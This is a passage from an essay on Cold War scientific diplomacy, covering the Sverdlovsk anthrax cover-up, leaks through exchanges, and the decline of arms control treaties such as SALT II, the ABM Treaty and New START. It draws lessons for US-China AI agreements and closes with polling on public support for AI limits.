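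Soviet doctors who had treated the victims briefed Meselson in Moscow in August 1986. That October one of them, Vladimir Nikiforov, lectured to Lederberg's group for two hours and showed slides of the autopsies. Afterward, Lederberg had "very little doubt" that the doctors had been describing intestinal anthrax, which people catch by eating infected meat. He thought it would be "extremely imprudent" for the US government to keep citing the outbreak as a violation of the treaty. Two of the doctors toured the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence.

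After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993 to investigate the anthrax outbreak there (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate the victims' families. They checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with survivors and relatives, and asked where each patient had been in early April 1979.

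The team mapped where 66 patients had probably been exposed, and 60 of these places were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, was at the strip's northern end. Five of the victims lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended reserve training at an army base beside Compound 19. Their course began on Monday 2 April, so they could not have caught the disease there earlier.

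The weather records from the city's airport pointed to the same day, 2 April, when the wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month it blew from that direction less than 2 per cent of the time. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason for those places to lie in a line downwind of a laboratory. The timing did not fit the meat explanation either, because the first patient fell ill on 4 April and the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April.

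The autopsies were also evidence against the official story. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* describes 42 autopsies, all showing the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, but they could not establish what its staff had been doing. Miller reports in *Anthrax Mystery* that a later genetic study found an ordinary strain. The outbreak is therefore evidence of an accident and a cover-up, but not of genetic engineering.

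Lederberg had judged the story mainly by whether it was consistent and whether the doctors seemed sincere. Scientists normally assume their colleagues report data honestly, and would get little done otherwise. He suggested gathering more evidence by interviewing survivors and families and asking to inspect the facility. But he mistakenly advised the government to drop the accusation before anyone had done either.

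Contacts made during the years of deception later helped to expose it. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors who had briefed Lederberg, co-authored the 1994 study. Alexei Yablokov sat on the Soviet delegation when the two academies met again in Washington in May 1988 (National Academy of Sciences (1988)). Four years later, as an adviser to President Yeltsin, he gave Meselson's team letters of introduction.

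The academies' talks did not uncover the weapons programme. American scientists visited a military medical institute in Leningrad on 7 October 1989 (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a secret weapons institute in the same city, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times in just over a year, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied its existence.

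### What leaks through exchanges

The 1986 meeting could also have helped the weapons programme directly. The Soviet scientists asked the Americans to relax limits on their access to biotechnology and genetic engineering, and the two sides discussed joint work on vaccines. The request was reasonable for a civilian institute, but the institute's director was promoting weapons that would defeat vaccines and antibiotics. His colleagues could have used whatever the visitors taught them.

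A common precaution is to share only basic science. American negotiators insisted on this in the late 1980s, while a Soviet state committee also wanted access to applied technology (The Scientist's *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact*). But the American list of acceptable subjects included the life sciences, which the Soviet biological weapons programme needed.

Even so, exchanges have probably leaked less than other channels. In 1982 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet military, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. Careless publication could also reveal useful information without any exchange. Leitenberg reports that Soviet weapons scientists learned from two books by a veteran of the wartime American programme,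 and apparently from Pentagon reports that gave technical details of biological bomblets.

In 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained secret information about nuclear warheads by espionage, and had also learned from meetings with foreign scientists, conferences and publications. They added that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined". This is a common difficulty with leaks, because a weapons designer rarely needs to copy a drawing. A hint about which approach failed can save years of work, and the person who gave it may not remember doing so.

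The clearest recent loss of AI secrets came through theft by an employee, not through dialogue between experts. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of files about the company's AI computing systems while he was working with Chinese firms. A scientist at a safety meeting knows some of the same things, but can't pass on that much detail in conversation.

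The United States now restricts contact with Chinese experts in several ways. Under its export rules, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California counts as exporting it to China, although published work and most basic research are exempt. A 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they had ties to institutions that support China's military. Since April 2025, most Chinese citizens have needed a special waiver to enter the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which also do important work on AI. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, the United States limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI.

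China has its own controls. A 2023 revision of its counter-espionage law widened the offence to cover any documents or data that bear on national security, without clearly defining which ones do. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. As with Topchiev, a Chinese participant may be unable to speak freely, but what an American tells him has a good chance of reaching his government.

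### The cost of suspicion

In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected he was a communist. It held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of ballistic missiles. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official, called this "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian's move to China probably transferred more knowledge than any exchange programme has.

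Later investigations also targeted the wrong people. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI suspected of giving warhead secrets to China, spent nine months in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised for his treatment. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, of sending a restricted design to China. They dropped the case after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device.

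The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage but often pursued academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and dropped the charges a year later. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country. These figures may be too high, because worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. But the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, so even a modest rise in departures would matter to American AI research.

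False accusations are hard to avoid when spies are rare. Suppose that ten of 10,000 visiting researchers are collecting secrets, and that investigators correctly flag nine of them but also wrongly flag 2 per cent of the rest. They will have 209 suspects, of whom 200 are innocent. Investigators can use the list to decide whom to examine more closely, but they would do great harm by treating everyone on it as a spy.

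### Safeguards

An agreed agenda helps participants prepare and notice when a conversation drifts towards secrets. The agenda for the 1986 talks combined proposals from both academies and included the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but the scientists had no authority to open the military facility. Each side can also keep out the topics it least wants to discuss, and a narrow agenda rules out the digressions in which people find unexpected common ground. It would be sensible for AI experts to start with the verification and protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues judge safest.

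Governments can brief scientists on what their hosts may be hiding and what the scientists themselves should not reveal, as an American arms control official did for Lederberg before he left for Moscow. But scientists lose some independence this way, since one who is briefed before a trip and answers officials' questions afterwards looks rather like Topchiev. The scientist's own government may also be deceiving the other side. Leitenberg describes how, after 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. He doubts that this affected Soviet decisions, but any American scientist who truthfully denied that the programme existed would have contradicted what the double agent was telling the Soviets.

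Independent measurement is the best protection against lies. Meselson's team bought a satellite photograph and got the Sverdlovsk wind data from an archive in Colorado, so nobody in Russia could have altered them to mislead the team. But the investigation came thirteen years after the deaths and needed a new government's consent, which a host can refuse. In May 1986 Fokin, a member of the Soviet Academy, turned down a visit by American specialists that Pugwash had raised, citing "a lack of questions for discussion" (Fokin 1986). Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but then let the talks on access fail, and three of its laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014.

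AI researchers have one advantage over the biologists. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a laboratory in another country can download the model and test the developer's claims without asking anyone. This would not work for a model that a company or an army keeps private. Publishing the weights also lets anyone use the model.

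## Why do agreements built by experts lose political support?

Experts can change a government's policy by persuading very few people. The case against missile defence reached a defence secretary, some presidential advisers and about half the Senate, while most voters paid it little attention. But those people eventually leave office, and their successors may listen to other experts or to none.

American law also makes treaties harder to join than to leave. A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, so 34 senators can block one, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. If each new president had a one-in-four chance of rejecting a treaty, it would have only a 24 per cent chance of outlasting five of them. The ABM Treaty outlasted five presidents after Nixon before the sixth, George W. Bush, withdrew from it.

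Since 1972 the United States has closed two bodies that gave arms control experts a place in government. It has also failed to ratify SALT II, the 1979 treaty capping American and Soviet missile launchers and bombers, and lost New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

| Body or treaty | How long it lasted | How it ended | Expert opinion at the time |
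|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | About 15 years, to 1973 | Nixon closed it | Largely united against his missile defence plans |
| SALT II | Never in force, but both sides kept to it until 1986 | Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote | Split |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 37 years, to 1999 | Clinton and Congress merged it into the State Department | Played little part |
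| ABM Treaty | Nearly 30 years, to 2002 | Bush withdrew | Split, after the Soviet Union had collapsed |
| New START | 15 years, to 2026 | It expired without a replacement | Split over how to respond to China |

### The president's scientists

The science advisory committee existed partly to check what *Advice and Dissent* calls the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. This helped a president who doubted the Pentagon but annoyed one who had already made up his mind. When Nixon asked for money for Safeguard in 1969, former members of the committee testified against the request, and one senator could not find any former science adviser who favoured deployment.

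Guyford Stever, who became science adviser after the committee closed, thought it simplistic to blame missile defence alone. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) adds that the National Security Council's staff had grown under Kennedy and taken over much of the scientists' defence work. The scientists moved on to subjects such as energy and pollution, where they could seldom give clear answers. President Johnson's aides also lost confidence in them during the Vietnam War.

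In his message to Congress, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), Nixon presented the closure of the White House science office as streamlining. He also said he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice about military technology. Congress had 60 days to object and did not. One congressman told Stever that "the president can organize his White House any way he wants". The scientists still largely agreed with one another, but they had no voters behind them, and their influence depended on a president who no longer wanted their advice.

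### SALT II and the split among the experts

By 1976 Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty, was warning that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the choice he feared the president would then face. The president could surrender, or he could retaliate against Soviet cities, which the Soviet government would already have evacuated, and lose American cities in return. Nitze didn't expect this to happen, but he thought the possibility would make Soviet leaders bolder in every crisis.

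Paul Nitze used the arms controllers' own term, strategic stability, to argue against the treaty they wanted. He put his case to Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, at a meeting of advisers in July 1976. Harold Brown, who had sat on the ABM delegation with Nitze, was among those who objected that Nitze's calculations assumed the worst. Paul Warnke, who had once worked for Nitze at the Pentagon, thought the nuclear balance was acceptable and wanted a permanent treaty before both sides built more weapons.

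Carter chose Warnke to run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and lead the negotiations. After Nitze attacked him in Senate hearings, the Senate confirmed Warnke as negotiator by 58 votes to 40, well short of the 67 that a treaty would need. According to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), Carter expected quick progress towards deep cuts but got a modest treaty after more than two years.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, 19 senators, more than half the number needed to block a treaty, then signed a letter setting out serious concerns. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

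The invasion of Afghanistan, the usual explanation for the treaty's failure, probably ended the chances of a treaty that was already in serious trouble. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, recalled in an interview that it had only about 55 votes before the invasion. Rowny had left the army to oppose the treaty, so he had a reason to say it was already lost. But his count is consistent with the senators' letter, and the split among the experts had given undecided senators a respectable reason to vote no.

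### An agency traded away

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed because of a political bargain. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted fewer foreign policy agencies. In April 1997 President Clinton, who needed Helms to allow a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed to merge the agency into the State Department. The Senate approved the convention within days, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999.

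In October 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although 32 Nobel laureates in physics had urged senators to approve it. An independent arms control agency might have built more support before the vote, but it could hardly have won the 19 additional votes the treaty needed.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

The theory behind the ABM Treaty concerned two countries with thousands of warheads. In 1998 North Korea tested a long-range missile, and many American politicians began to want a defence against a country that might one day have a handful. The former Pentagon official Eric Edelman recounts in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?*, a 2021 brief for the think tank CSBA, how Clinton tried and failed to amend the treaty to allow a limited missile defence. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make such a defence national policy.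 Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in June 2002.

In 2000, fifty American Nobel laureates urged Clinton not to deploy the missile defense system, arguing that it would offer little protection and gravely harm the country's security. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*, the Bush administration dismissed the State Department's entire scientific panel on arms control, chaired by Richard Garwin, and did not replace it until 2005.

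Part of the theory was out of date, since nobody in 1972 had been worried about North Korean missiles. The old warning that a small defence might grow still applied to Russia and China. It is hard to say whether that warning was right. In May 2002, after the United States had announced its withdrawal, Russia signed a treaty committing both countries to very large cuts in deployed warheads. But in 2018 President Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

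### The end of New START

New START was in political difficulty from the beginning. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously, but it approved New START by 71 votes to 26, only six more than necessary. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

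American officials complained that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. China therefore has little reason to accept limits now.

A third power makes limits harder to design. Suppose the United States and Russia each have 1,550 deployed warheads, China builds up to 1,000, and the United States wants to match its two rivals combined. It would need 2,550. If Russia then matched the United States, the American target would rise to 3,550, and so on. Schelling would answer that a country needs enough warheads to retaliate, not as many as everyone else combined. American experts disagree about whether the ability to retaliate is still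 enough.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, accepted that China's build-up was a serious problem. But she argued in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) that the United States could have kept the limits for one more year while planning its response to China, and that without them Russia could add warheads quickly. She proposed only a short extension, so China's rise does not fully explain why the government let the limits expire.

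Experts can draft a treaty, but they can't make a president open talks. Trump wanted "our Nuclear Experts" to work on a better treaty, according to a post quoted in PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. Ten months later, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

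### Do institutions keep an idea alive?

Haas and Adler expected institutions to preserve experts' ideas after the balance of power changed. The ABM Treaty is their best example, because it outlived the Soviet Union by a decade. It also restrained the Reagan administration, which was unsympathetic to it. In 1985 administration officials announced that the treaty allowed them to test new kinds of missile defence in space. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record of the 1972 ratification debate, concluded that the treaty did not allow such tests, and helped to persuade Congress to withhold money for them.

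Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). After New START expired, the Russian foreign minister likewise said Russia would respect its limits as long as the United States did.

A less flattering explanation is that these limits lasted while they required governments to give up little. Nobody in the 1980s had a missile defence worth deploying across a whole country, and a government may keep to a limit it had no plans to exceed. The ABM Treaty ended soon after American leaders decided they wanted a defence and could build one.

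An institution can also survive while the people in it change. In 1973 Nixon cut the arms control agency's budget by about a third and replaced many of its senior officials. In 1981 Reagan put the agency under Eugene Rostow, a rival of the experts who had created it. Rostow had helped Nitze lead the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT II. Nitze and Rowny became Reagan's arms negotiators.

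Haas predicted only that institutions would preserve cooperation for a time, and a period of seven years fits that prediction as well as one of thirty. The record is better evidence that a treaty with a legal text and defenders in Congress can delay a policy change than that it can prevent one.

### What protest added

Mass movements and experts had almost opposite strengths. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf used case studies and a statistical test to study American protests against nuclear testing, missile defence and the arms race. He found that protest could put arms control on the agenda and help a president get a treaty ratified, but had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began (summarised in Knopf 2018, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*).

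Eisenhower was open to arms control but wanted to start with other measures, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Protests at home and abroad against radioactive fallout convinced his administration that it had to halt testing first. The protesters wanted all tests to stop, but the 1963 treaty moved testing underground, which removed most of the fallout and with it much of the public's interest.

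The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The Reagan administration had planned to rearm before negotiating. Knopf finds that the campaign made the administration start talks with the Soviet Union earlier than planned and speed up work on its own proposals, but the government never adopted the freeze. Cameron also partly credits protests in the United States and Western Europe for Reagan's greater willingness to talk.

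Many voters supported the nuclear freeze but cared more about other issues. Polls regularly found around 70 per cent of Americans in favour, yet in 1984 Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states against an opponent who had endorsed it.

There are too few cases to tell whether treaties with popular movements behind them last longer. The 1963 test ban followed years of protest and is still in force, but it let the nuclear powers keep testing. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed huge demonstrations in Europe and lasted 31 years, about as long as the ABM Treaty, which had no comparable movement behind it.

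### The democratic objection

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political theorist Robert Dahl argued that citizens of democracies had in effect handed decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians. He thought that experts might know more about missiles than other people but had no special knowledge of which risks were worth taking or whose lives to endanger.

Nitze's calculations show how a technical figure can hide such a choice. At the 1976 meeting he warned that American retaliation might kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. That would have been about 12 million people. Someone had to judge whether the prospect of so many deaths would deter Soviet leaders, and whether the United States should seek the ability to kill more, because studies of warheads and shelters could not settle either question.

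Secrecy makes the problem worse, because voters can't correct advice they never see. In 1970 Congressman Henry Reuss asked for a report that Garwin had led for the White House on a planned supersonic airliner. It recommended that the government stop paying for the aircraft. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, refused to release the report and wrote that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. *Advice and Dissent* concludes that DuBridge evidently meant to deceive Reuss about its findings.

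People in other countries have even less say. Cameron shows that American and Soviet leaders used arms control partly to preserve their own dominance. The 1963 test ban made it harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, and many governments in Eastern and Western Europe worried that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would lead to joint rule by the two superpowers. The meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026 revived the complaint. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, objected especially to the three leaders' shared hostility to international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he told Reuters (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

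Outsiders sometimes gain from a deal between two powers. The limit on Soviet missile defences helped keep the small nuclear forces of Britain and France credible. Outsiders can also change the terms if the negotiators need their goodwill. In 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed letting the Soviet Union keep 100 intermediate-range warheads in Asia. Japan objected, and the final treaty banned the missiles everywhere. Countries without an ally in the negotiations have no such protection. An American-Chinese agreement on AI could delay useful technology for billions of people, or leave them exposed to dangers that the two governments had decided to accept.

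Defenders of expert diplomacy can reply that some bargains are possible only in private. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. He had days to act, and a public debate might have made the concession impossible. But leaders who negotiate this way still have to face elections, and a treaty has to pass the Senate, as Carter found with SALT II.

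That defence of secrecy is convincing for a crisis but much less so for a policy that lasts decades. Kennedy's officials denied the bargain over missiles in Turkey for years, so voters could not hold anyone to account for it. A government can keep its negotiating position and weapon designs secret and still publish its main choices, such as how much undetected cheating it would accept and what it would give up to reduce the danger.

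### Is there public support for limits on AI?

American polls show plenty of support for AI rules in principle. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while about 9 per cent preferred speed. That year the Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of AI experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

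Support for safety rules doesn't necessarily mean support for a treaty with China. About four in five respondents to the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so well over half must have wanted both safety rules and an American lead. An agreement with China might force them to choose, and the survey doesn't show which they would give up because it asked about each goal separately.

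The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found in 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or never be built. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute had an interest in the result, and few people object to proof of safety until they learn what they would have to give up for it. The freeze campaign had similar levels of public support.

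AI experts have made only limited use of public support. The Future of Life Institute invited the public to sign its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and more than 100,000 people did. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have mostly presented their statements to officials. The coalition of researchers, military leaders and diplomats that Fujimoto and Benz propose could design good limits, but it could not win an election or ratify a treaty.

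Public pressure might also be stronger in the United States than in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is very large. China's government also allows little independent campaigning. An American movement could push Washington towards talks, as the freeze campaign did, but Beijing would face little such pressure at home and might wait for Washington to make the first concession.
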